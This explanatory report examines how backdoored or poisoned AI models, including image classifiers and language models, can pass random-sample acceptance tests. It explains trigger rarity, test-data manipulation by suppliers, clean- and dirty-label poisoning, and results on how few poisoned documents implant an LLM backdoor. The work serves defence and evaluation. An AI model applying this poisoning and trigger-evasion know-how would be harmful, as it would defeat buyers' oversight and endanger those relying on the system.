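# Backdoored military AI models and the limits of random-sample acceptance testing

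## Backdoors, triggers and the acceptance test

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is deliberately planted, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase that the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Many researchers call backdoors trojans. Backdoors are a particular concern for an armed force that buys a model from a contractor, because buyers usually check a model by running it on a sample of ordinary inputs and counting the mistakes, and ordinary inputs seldom contain the trigger.

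Most publicly disclosed cases have so far been academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This is the final report of TrojAI, a research program on detecting backdoors that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2019. The program's researchers also tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is modest reassurance because, as the report acknowledges, a detector can always miss a backdoor.

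### How a model learns

Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer who suspects sabotage can read. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that machine learning developers let a model learn the procedure for reaching the right answer rather than design it themselves. The model learns from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback when an output is wrong.

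To build software that sorts people in photographs into soldiers and civilians, for example, a team first collects thousands of photographs and labels each one. Engineers then choose an architecture, which is in effect a very long formula with blanks for numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. A training program combines a photograph's pixel values with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for "soldier" and a score for "civilian". It compares the result with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It goes through the whole collection many times and stops when the results no longer improve. The contractor delivers the formula with its final weights.

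Training is guided only by a numerical measure of error, so the model learns whatever patterns in the examples predict the labels, whether or not anyone intended them. If people in fatigues are labelled "soldier", the model will treat fatigues as evidence for that label. An attacker who can add a pattern to the examples can make the model learn that pattern too.

A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and a large language model has billions. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, but they are only numbers. A single weight need not represent an object such as a helmet or a rifle, and it can affect the model's answers to many photographs. The Department of Defense warns its testers that the weights generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model solves. Reading the training program's source code cannot rule out a fault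 either, because the fault may be in the training examples.

Existing tools help only partly. Some show which parts of a photograph most influenced the network's answer, but they are useful only once a tester has a suspicious photograph. Others prove mathematically that a network will never produce a given output under stated conditions. The guidebook cites a tool that did this for a network of 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. The analyst must also specify in advance which behaviour to rule out, and this is hard to do without knowing the trigger.

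### The purchase and the test

An honest contractor may unknowingly deliver a sabotaged model. Many contractors take a base model that someone else has trained and continue training it on a smaller set of examples for the customer's task, a step known as fine-tuning. IARPA warns on its program page, *TrojAI*, that a backdoor in the base model could survive this step. It also points out that developers use public, crowdsourced data sets too large for anyone to secure or monitor.

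The buyer sees little of this history. Reese and colleagues note that an organisation acquiring a model often has little or no access to the original training data. In some defence systems, the government cannot even run the model separately from the equipment around it. The buyer is left with the acceptance test, which a delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it.

The usual test uses examples that were left out of training. A model can score well on its training photographs by memorising them, so testers need new ones to measure whether it has learned anything general. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense, and may reserve part of that share for an outside test organisation. The department advises testers to verify that the training and test data are statistically similar. This is sound practice for measuring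 ordinary performance, but it also means that an object rare in the training data will tend to be rare in the test data.

In *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in image classifiers, the buyer's decision comes down to one inequality. The buyer accepts the model F if

A(F, D) ≥ a

where D is the held-back data, A(F, D) is the share of D that the model classifies correctly, and a is the accuracy the buyer demands. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, a service-level agreement between the buyer and the supplier can fix the threshold. Both papers assume that the attacker never sees the buyer's test data.

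Keeping the test questions secret protects the buyer less than one might expect. Secrecy stops a supplier from tuning a model to the questions, but an attacker with a backdoor does not need to know them, because a model that handles ordinary photographs well will pass on any fair sample of those photographs.

Accuracy is also an average, so a model can score well while failing in the one case that matters. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

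### The soldier and the patch

IARPA illustrates backdoors with a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians. It relies mainly on whether a person wears fatigues, but an attacker has made it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian, so troops who sew on the patch are not counted as soldiers.

| Person in the photograph | Sound model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier without the patch | soldier | soldier |
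| Civilian without the patch | civilian | civilian |
| Civilian with the patch | civilian | civilian |
| Soldier with the patch | soldier | civilian |

The two models differ only in the last row. A test that contains no photographs of that kind cannot distinguish them, however many other photographs it contains.

The attacker wants good behaviour on ordinary inputs and the chosen misbehaviour on triggered ones, and researchers measure the two separately. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines attack success rate as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) applies both measures to text models that a practitioner has downloaded or paid a third party to train.

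Suppose a tester had 200 photographs of soldiers wearing the patch, and the model classified 196 of them as civilians. The attack success rate would be 98 percent. The tester should leave out civilians wearing the patch, because "civilian" is the correct label for them and counting them would inflate the rate. Even a sound model will misclassify a few soldiers as civilians, so the tester should also report a sound model's error rate on the same photographs. The buyer can measure clean accuracy with the ordinary photographs it already has, but measuring the attack success rate requires photographs containing the trigger, and the buyer does not know what the trigger is.

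IARPA's example works best if the trigger is one particular patch, unusual enough that ordinary photographs hardly ever show it. Soldiers commonly wear patches, so an acceptance test would expose a backdoor that responded to all of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, half of them of soldiers, and a pass mark of 95 percent, and the model would score 97 percent if nothing triggered the backdoor. If one soldier in ten wears a patch that triggers it, the model gets those 50 soldiers wrong, its score drops to about 92 percent, and the buyer rejects it. If none of them wears such a patch, the model passes.

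The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this condition in its glossary definition of *trojan*. Under that definition, the trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment" so that it doesn't reduce the model's normal effectiveness or make users suspicious. IARPA states the same condition but also allows a trigger that exists naturally in the world, if it is present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the model. A patch that enemy troops don't wear until the day of an operation would qualify. In both cases, the attacker relies on the test conditions being different from those of the attack.

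### Errors, adversarial examples and backdoors

Every classifier makes mistakes, and most have nothing to do with sabotage. A model with no backdoor may mistake a hunter in camouflage for a soldier, or miss a soldier in a raincoat. If hunters and raincoats are common where the system will operate, a large, representative test will show roughly how often these errors happen.

An adversarial example does involve an attacker, but one who acts later. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a modified input that makes a model misbehave once it is in use. The attacker leaves the model as its makers intended and searches for a change to the input that exploits a weakness the model already has. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and have put black and white stickers on road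 signs to make a classifier misread them.

A backdoor attacker has to plant a weakness in the model before delivery and then get the trigger in front of it in the field. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. If a model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, the buyer needs a more robust model. A backdoor means that somebody in the supply chain is hostile, so other products from the same source also become suspect.

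A buyer testing the model from outside, however, sees only wrong answers. Suppose a tester finds that the classifier labels soldiers as civilians whenever a striped square appears on the sleeve. An attacker may have trained the model to do this, or the training photographs may have contained many civilians in striped jackets. The tester may also have constructed an adversarial example by trying one square after another until one worked.

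Throughout their program, the TrojAI teams had trouble telling trojans from ordinary model flaws. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that causes a network to behave in a specific way when its input contains a specific trigger, but they concede that this definition is hard to use for detection. If a network consistently misclassifies one category of input, a tester may be unable to tell whether it contains a trojan or is just badly trained. False alarms were a major issue, and many turned out to be plain misclassification. Adversarial examples caused similar trouble. When a patch added to an image produces strong misclassification, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example, and researchers have shown that an attacker can use an adversarial pattern as a backdoor's trigger. Some adversarial patterns are "universal", meaning that one small change fools a model on most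 images, which looks very much like the effect of a trigger.

The TrojAI program's test team tried to build models in which planted triggers would be easy to tell apart from ordinary errors and adversarial examples. It trained the models to be as accurate as possible, which left fewer ordinary errors to confuse the detectors. It also made them as robust against adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that a strong response to a patch was more likely to come from a planted trigger. The detectors still confused the categories, and the research teams had to add filters to remove false alarms. The test team also knew which models it had sabotaged, whereas a military buyer testing a contractor's model has neither that knowledge nor a model built to make backdoors easier to distinguish.

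A model can acquire a weakness much like a backdoor by accident. If it has only seen cows on grass, it may come to depend on the grass, and an enemy who discovers this shortcut can exploit it as if he had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Fatigues and the patch are both patterns that predict a label, and the model's weights need not show why either pattern was in the data.

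### The outsourced model

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what he can access and what resources the defender has. Reese and colleagues adopt one that resembles a defence purchase, in which a third party develops the model and the buyer has to validate what arrives. *SoK* lists the attacker's routes as poisoning the training data, inserting malicious code and changing the weights directly. *Fine-Pruning* assumes a severe threat model, in which the attacker fully controls the training data and procedure, may even set weights by hand, and lacks access only to the buyer's held-back data.

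A corrupt contractor would have that much power, but a single employee, or a stranger who tampered with a public data set, would usually have less. The buyer has a finished model and some test data, and cannot tell from these which of them, if any, tampered with the model.

Reese and colleagues see two options for such a buyer. One is to inspect the model for a backdoor and then decide whether to trust it, accepting that the inspection may miss one. The other is to treat every model as compromised and alter it in the hope of destroying any backdoor. This lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, with no benefit if the model was sound, and it may only weaken a real backdoor. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Kristopher Reese, the program's manager, said that his teams could put trojans into models with relative ease, but that detecting them could be harder, especially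 in larger models.

A government team that trains its own model under controlled conditions reduces the risk of a backdoor but does not eliminate it. Modern systems need more training data than anyone can check example by example, and Reese and colleagues warn that data from the internet may contain a trigger.

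## Why random test samples miss the trigger

If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, a standard statistical bound lets the buyer conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The same model may fail 95 percent of the time when an attacker shows it the trigger. Both figures can be correct because the failure rate depends on how often the trigger appears, which the attacker controls in the field.

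### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random. It then handles a single input correctly with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, so that a failure on one input makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, the model handles n inputs in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

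(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model passes all n random tests, the tester sets the upper bound at the failure rate that would produce a clean run 5 percent of the time, because any higher rate would produce one less often. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is above about 30. For 3,000 clean passes, the exact bound is 0.0998 percent and the approximation gives 0.1 percent.

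Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out this derivation for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without serious injury. They took the 3/n approximation, known as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. None of the series they examined included a major vascular injury that caused death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

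Prior knowledge can lower the bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss 167 patients who received a new contrast agent for radiology without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. An analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one, which harms about 15 patients in 10,000, can combine that expectation with the data and arrive at 0.11 percent. A military buyer might reason the same way from years of good experience with a contractor's earlier models, but that experience mostly concerns ordinary faults. It is weak evidence about tampering, because a model whose backdoor has not yet been triggered has the same good record as a model without one.

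### How the trigger rate changes the result

Let q be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, e the model's error rate on inputs without it, and a the attack success rate. The overall failure rate f is then

f = (1 − q)e + qa

To keep the formula simple, q counts only inputs on which the attacker's chosen answer is wrong, so it again excludes civilians wearing the patch.

During the acceptance test, q is the rate at which the trigger occurs naturally. If that rate is one in a million, the attack succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the ordinary error rate is 0.1 percent, about the highest consistent with 3,000 inputs passing without an error, then the backdoor adds less than one failure per million inputs to roughly 1,000 ordinary errors. The chance that 3,000 random inputs include the trigger is 1 − (1 − q)^3000, or 0.3 percent. For a 95 percent chance of including it, the tester needs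 about 3 million inputs. At ten seconds per photograph, labelling that many would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

| Natural trigger rate | Chance that 3,000 tests include the trigger | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | about 3 million |
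| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

*BadNets* describes an experiment in which researchers put a bright pixel in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner was always dark in the ordinary images. They trained 90 sabotaged networks, one for every way of turning one digit into another. On images without the pixel, the networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below a sound network's to 0.17 points above it. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9 percent of the time. A buyer could test a network on every ordinary image without encountering the trigger.

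In the field, the attacker controls q. If all enemy soldiers wear the patch, q is 1, the first term of the formula disappears, and the failure rate equals the attack success rate. It rises from 0.1 percent to 95 percent with no change to the model's weights. Even with the trigger on only one input in ten, the model fails 9.6 percent of the time. With the trigger on one in a hundred, it fails about 1 percent of the time, still ten times the rate the buyer thought he was accepting.

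If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, that supports a failure rate below 0.1 percent, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The bound does not apply to inputs that an enemy has selected. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that very rare failures are worth studying because inputs that hardly ever occur in one setting can become common in another, especially when an adversary chooses them.

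One response is to include the attacker's share explicitly in the calculation. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, does this for language models. It estimates how often a fleet of them will violate a safety policy if a given fraction of users is hostile, and lets the analyst vary that fraction. A military buyer could calculate f for several values of q in the same way, but would also need a value for a, which the buyer cannot measure. The cautious choice is to set it at 100 percent, but then the formula shows only that a backdoored model fails whenever the attacker wants it to.

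### A whole fleet at once

The bound also assumes independence, because its derivation multiplies the same probability n times. Ordinary errors in a varied sample may be nearly independent, but failures caused by a trigger are not, since every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor.

If 100 drones run one model and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a mission, the force loses a drone about once in ten missions and will practically never lose ten on the same mission. Suppose instead that ordinary errors are negligible, but on one mission in 1,000 the enemy displays the trigger to all the drones and about 95 of them fail. The average failure rate is almost the same, at 0.095 percent, but all the failures come on that one mission. A commander who planned from the average alone would have only a few spares to replace about 95 lost drones.

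Ordinary software has failed in this way. In February 2007, F-22 fighters on the aircraft's first overseas deployment lost several computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line between Hawaii and Okinawa, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). Several pilots tried to restart the systems, failed, and turned back to Hawaii with tanker support. The newspaper reported six aircraft, while other accounts give eight or twelve. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force would confirm only a software problem involving the navigation system.

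In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre points out that anyone could have anticipated the date line, but testing had not identified its effect on the software. No number of Air Force flights over the continental United States would have exposed the fault. The date line worked much like a trigger that never occurs naturally in the test area, except that nobody had planted it and no enemy controlled it.

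*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and act on a user's behalf. If many agents share a component that contains a dormant instruction, one widely distributed email could activate it in all of them. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind, although researchers have demonstrated its separate steps.

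Backup systems also add less protection when they share a cause of failure. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but two copies of a backdoored model given the same trigger will usually fail together. The overlap can be large even without sabotage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents running on the same model failed 39.4 and 37.2 percent of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of missions, but both failed on 36.3 percent. Some of the overlap may come from setups in which one agent handed its work to the other and passed on its errors. Yet agents that worked in parallel and ran on models from different vendors also tended to fail on the same missions.

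A buyer can look for shared failures by comparing how many occur with how many would be expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports this comparison for 48 versions of a program written by AI agents, each run on a million inputs. The comparison requires failures, and 27 of the 48 versions had none. Two copies of a backdoored model could also show no failures until the trigger appeared.

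### What more tests can do

Larger tests help against an attacker who picks a fairly common trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input per 1,000, then 3,000 random tests have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once and include it three times on average, though the tester may still not notice it.

Most models also make ordinary mistakes, which can hide the errors a backdoor causes. A model with a 2 percent ordinary error rate will make about 60 errors in 3,000 tests, and chance alone commonly moves that number by 8 in either direction. The backdoor adds roughly three errors, so a tester who counts 63 has no reason to suspect anything. He would need about 140,000 tests to detect the difference by counting errors, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the backdoor. He would also have to know that a sound model's error rate is exactly 2 percent,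 which he normally does not.

Examining the errors works better than counting them. If someone has listed every object in the test photographs, three soldiers with the same rare patch among 63 errors should stand out. Sixty ordinary errors would include three or more photographs of a given one-in-1,000 object in only about one in 30,000 such tests. But the list has to include patches, and this method fails if the trigger is a faint pattern that nobody would think to list. The attacker can also choose a trigger that is ten times rarer. A test of 3,000 photographs will probably not include it, and if it does, the trigger will most likely appear once and cause one unexplained error among 60 others.

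Random sampling fails completely for rarer events. Wu and Hilton note that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, so the tester cannot distinguish one chance in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion. Estimating an event's probability precisely also takes more runs than observing it once. According to the calculation in *SCARCE*, measuring a probability of about one in 100,000 to within 10 percent takes on the order of 10 million runs.

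*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. The probability matters for forecasting ordinary accidents, but a buyer worried about sabotage needs only to find a failure. The trigger's natural rate stops mattering once the enemy controls the inputs, and a single triggered failure, correctly recognised, would be enough to reject the model.

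### Choosing the inputs instead of drawing them

A stratified test divides the possible inputs into groups and takes a set number from each. If soldiers in snow make up one photograph in 1,000, a random test of 3,000 photographs will contain about three of them. A stratified test might contain 300. If the model handles all 300 correctly, the zero-failure bound for that group is 1 percent, whereas three correct answers would support almost no conclusion. Stratified testing is good practice for any rare but important condition, and it will catch a backdoor whose trigger is common within one of the groups.

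In targeted testing, the testers guess what the trigger might be and make inputs that contain it. If the guess is correct, q rises from one in a million to 1. With an attack success rate of 95 percent, a single photograph of a soldier wearing the trigger patch has a 95 percent chance of setting off the backdoor, and two photographs have a 99.75 percent chance if the results are independent. A correct guess therefore reduces the number of photographs needed from 3 million to one or two. In practice, testers would take more, and would photograph each soldier with and without the patch to check that the patch, not the soldier's pose, causes the error.

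Testers do not have to guess the exact trigger if they guess the right family of triggers. If they suspect a unit patch, and 200 patches are in use in the region, they can test ten photographs of each. That makes 2,000 photographs, fewer than the random test uses. They can do the same with coloured tape, vehicle markings or camouflage nets. This testing is worth doing even if nobody has sabotaged the model, because it can also reveal natural trojans.

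Searching for the trigger stops working when testers cannot narrow down the family of possible triggers. A short phrase is about the simplest trigger for a language model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If the trigger is a single token, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts a second can test them all in 48 seconds. There are about 2.3 billion ordered pairs of tokens, which would take 27 days. Sequences of three tokens have about 112 trillion combinations, which would take about 3,500 years. These times are for one prompt per phrase, and testing would take longer if the phrase worked only at the end of a message or only in a certain kind of document. A backdoor that also responds to similar phrases would be easier to find, but testers cannot assume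 that it does.

Matsuoka lists many kinds of triggers other than short phrases: dates, languages, particular software tools, the contents of an email, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Physical objects and the meaning of a scene can also be triggers. Some triggers do not exist in the test environment. For example, testing a language model in a chat window reveals little about a trigger that depends on a tool the model will receive only after delivery. More generally, Scharre notes that testing every environmental condition becomes effectively impossible as systems and their surroundings grow more complex.

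Software can help guess which inputs produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton studied ways of estimating how often a small language model produces a particular output, using 65,536 runs of the model for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They compared the estimates with true values obtained by running each model on more than 4 billion random inputs per input distribution. One of their approaches, importance sampling, uses the model's own calculations to find changes to the input that make the output more likely. It samples more of these inputs, then weights each one to correct for the oversampling. This method clearly beat random sampling, but the analyst has to name the output in advance, and the method will probably fail if the search cannot find any input that produces it.

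Their other approach records the model's internal values on random inputs and extrapolates from them to the rare case, so it does not need to find an input that produces it. It also beat random sampling, though it generally did worse than importance sampling. These experiments concerned rare outputs of ordinary models, not planted backdoors, and a saboteur has a strong incentive to make the trigger hard to find by gradual improvement. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) builds on cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. Its backdoor fired 87 percent of the time with the right secret key and 49 percent with a random one, which is no better than chance.

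### Test data from the contractor

All the calculations so far assume that the buyer has a fair sample with correct labels. Often the buyer has to rely on the supplier for one or both. *BadNets* notes that model repositories typically offer validation data alongside the model, and that a user with no private data can only test on that. A defence contractor may likewise be the only party with enough photographs from the right sensor.

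A hostile supplier can leave every photograph that contains the trigger out of the test sample. A trigger that occurs naturally in one input per 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 3,000, but no chance of appearing in this one. The remaining photographs may all be genuine, so checking them individually would not reveal the omission.

False labels can do more damage than missing photographs. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test photographs show soldiers wearing the patch, and the supplier has labelled all 30 "civilian". The backdoored model answers "civilian" for 28 or 29 of them, and the scoring program counts those answers as correct. A sound model answers "soldier" and loses one percentage point. A buyer who compares two bids on accuracy would then choose the contractor with the backdoored model.

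This can happen to an honest contractor too. If a stranger slips triggered photographs with false labels into the contractor's collection, and they make up 1 percent of it, they will also make up about 1 percent of any part held back at random for testing. The contractor trains on some of the mislabeled photographs, tests on the rest, and sees excellent results on both.

Near-duplicate photographs can unintentionally weaken a test. If the 3,000 photographs are 30 frames from each of 100 short videos, and the model tends to get all of a video's frames right or all of them wrong, the buyer has closer to 100 independent results than 3,000. The zero-failure bound then rises from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent.

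The buyer's best protection is to collect and label the test inputs without the supplier's help. The TrojAI program took similar care when it tested backdoor detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST withheld the test models from the research teams and ran the teams' software on its own machines with no network connection. This stopped information about the test from leaking and prevented the researchers from solving cases by hand. A buyer can run a contractor's model under the same conditions.

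If the buyer has to use the contractor's data, his own staff can relabel part of it. If 1 percent of the photographs have false labels, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A single wrong label looks like a clerical error, so if the check finds one, the staff should relabel the whole set and look for an object that the mislabelled photographs have in common. Relabelling will not restore photographs that the supplier removed.

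## Implanting a trigger through training data

An attacker can implant a backdoor through data poisoning by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the answer he wants, or by altering existing examples to do so. He does not need access to the model or the computers that train it, because the developer creates the backdoor by training the model on those examples.

### Why poisoning works

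Suppose a contractor trains the soldier classifier on 100,000 photographs, including 200 that an attacker slipped in. Those 200 show soldiers wearing a particular patch, but are labeled "civilian". Early in training, the model learns that fatigues predict "soldier", so it classifies nearly all the ordinary photographs correctly and gets the 200 wrong. The training program keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error, and the 200 now make up much of it. Relying less on fatigues would fix those errors but make the model misclassify thousands of ordinary photographs. The patch appears in all 200 and almost nowhere else, so treating it as strong evidence for "civilian" fixes the errors with almost no effect on the other photographs.

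A toy model with three numbers shows the result. It adds up a score for each photograph and labels the person a soldier if the score is above zero and a civilian otherwise. Fatigues count +4, ordinary clothes −4 and the patch −8. Without the patch, a soldier scores 4 and a civilian scores −4, as in a sound model. A soldier with the patch scores −4, so the model classifies him as a civilian. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changes because the −8 applies only when the patch is present.

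Examples the model keeps getting wrong also have a disproportionate influence on training. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the usual training method adjusts the weights more for examples the model handles badly than for those it already gets right.

A model needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one". Ordinary data use only some of the features that a large model can represent, and an attacker can put his trigger in an unused one. Manoj and Blum prove that a learning problem is vulnerable to the extent that a model can memorise arbitrary answers for inputs that ordinary data never contain. Some problems leave no room for this, and there the attack cannot succeed. In one of the vulnerable settings, the number m of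 poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. V is so large for a modern network that the formula gives no usable estimate, but it does suggest that a developer cannot dilute the poison by adding more clean examples.

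In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how poisoning affects clean accuracy in a very simple model, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. If the attacker poisons a share π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². When π is 1 percent, π² is one part in 10,000, and the change is far too small for an acceptance test to detect. They also calculated that an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times stronger if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do. In their experiments with small image sets, networks that learn features were also easier to poison.

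### BadNets

Later papers credit *BadNets*, by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University, with the first backdoor attacks on neural networks. *BadNets* starts from a design that would suit an attacker: one network reads the image, a second looks for the trigger, and a third chooses between their answers. An attacker cannot use this design because a buyer who has specified the architecture would notice the extra networks. The experiment tested whether one ordinary network could learn all three tasks from poisoned examples.

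Besides the 90 one-pixel networks, the researchers trained a network to read every digit carrying the trigger as the next one up. It misread 0.48 percent of clean images, compared with 0.50 percent for a network without a backdoor, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99 percent of triggered images. Some of the small pattern detectors in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

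The traffic-sign models classified US signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers digitally pasted these onto images of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit".

| Trigger used in training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
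|---|---|---|---|
| None (sound model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three models. But the model with the bomb trigger scored 12 points lower on speed-limit signs than the sound model. Reporting accuracy for each class takes little extra work and would have given the buyer reason to question that model, although buyers seldom have a sound model for comparison. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

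BadNets then tested what happens when an innocent user downloads a backdoored US model and retrains its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs, better than the 72.7 percent of a model derived from a sound US network. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6 percent, against 70.2 percent for the sound model. The paper's best-known figure, a drop of about 25 percentage points from the sound model's score on triggered signs, comes from a version in which the attacker had amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. That version scored 45.1 percent on triggered signs and 68.3 percent on clean signs. Amplifying neurons requires control of the weights, which someone who can only add training examples does not have.

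The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process, so he had little reason to limit the number of poisoned images. *BadNets* reports that the digit attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10 percent of the training set. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images (0.15 percent) were enough.

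### Wrong labels and correct labels

All of these poisoned images had wrong labels, which researchers call dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, a human checker would agree with the label on every poisoned example, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

An inspector can find wrong labels fairly easily. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would on average have included fewer than one. An inspector who sees 20 mislabelled images with the same mark in the corner has good reason to suspect sabotage.

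Correct labels avoid this check, but they also remove the pressure on the model to learn the trigger. If a civilian wearing the patch is easy to recognise as a civilian, the model can classify the photograph correctly without using the patch. Turner and colleagues found that adding only a trigger to correctly labelled images mostly failed. Even when a quarter of a class's images carried it, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class out of ten. They also had to distort the images slightly, so that a person could still recognise the subject but the model could not do so easily. The trigger then became the easiest clue for the model to use. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for half of the classes, with no apparent change in clean accuracy. A fainter trigger, which a person would be less likely to notice, required at least 300 images.

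*Narcissus* (2022) reports a correct-label attack that poisoned only 0.05 percent of the training set. The attacker had representative examples of the class he wanted the model to choose and did not need to know the rest of the data. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes correct-label attacks as generally less effective, because they need more poisoned data and succeed less often. If a buyer has every label checked, an attack therefore becomes harder, but the data may still be poisoned.

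### How many poisoned examples

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. For language models, they commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns. This made large models look relatively safe, because their training sets are so big. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1 percent of that is about 155,000 documents.

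Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began as normal text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. The backdoor made the model write gibberish when the phrase appeared.

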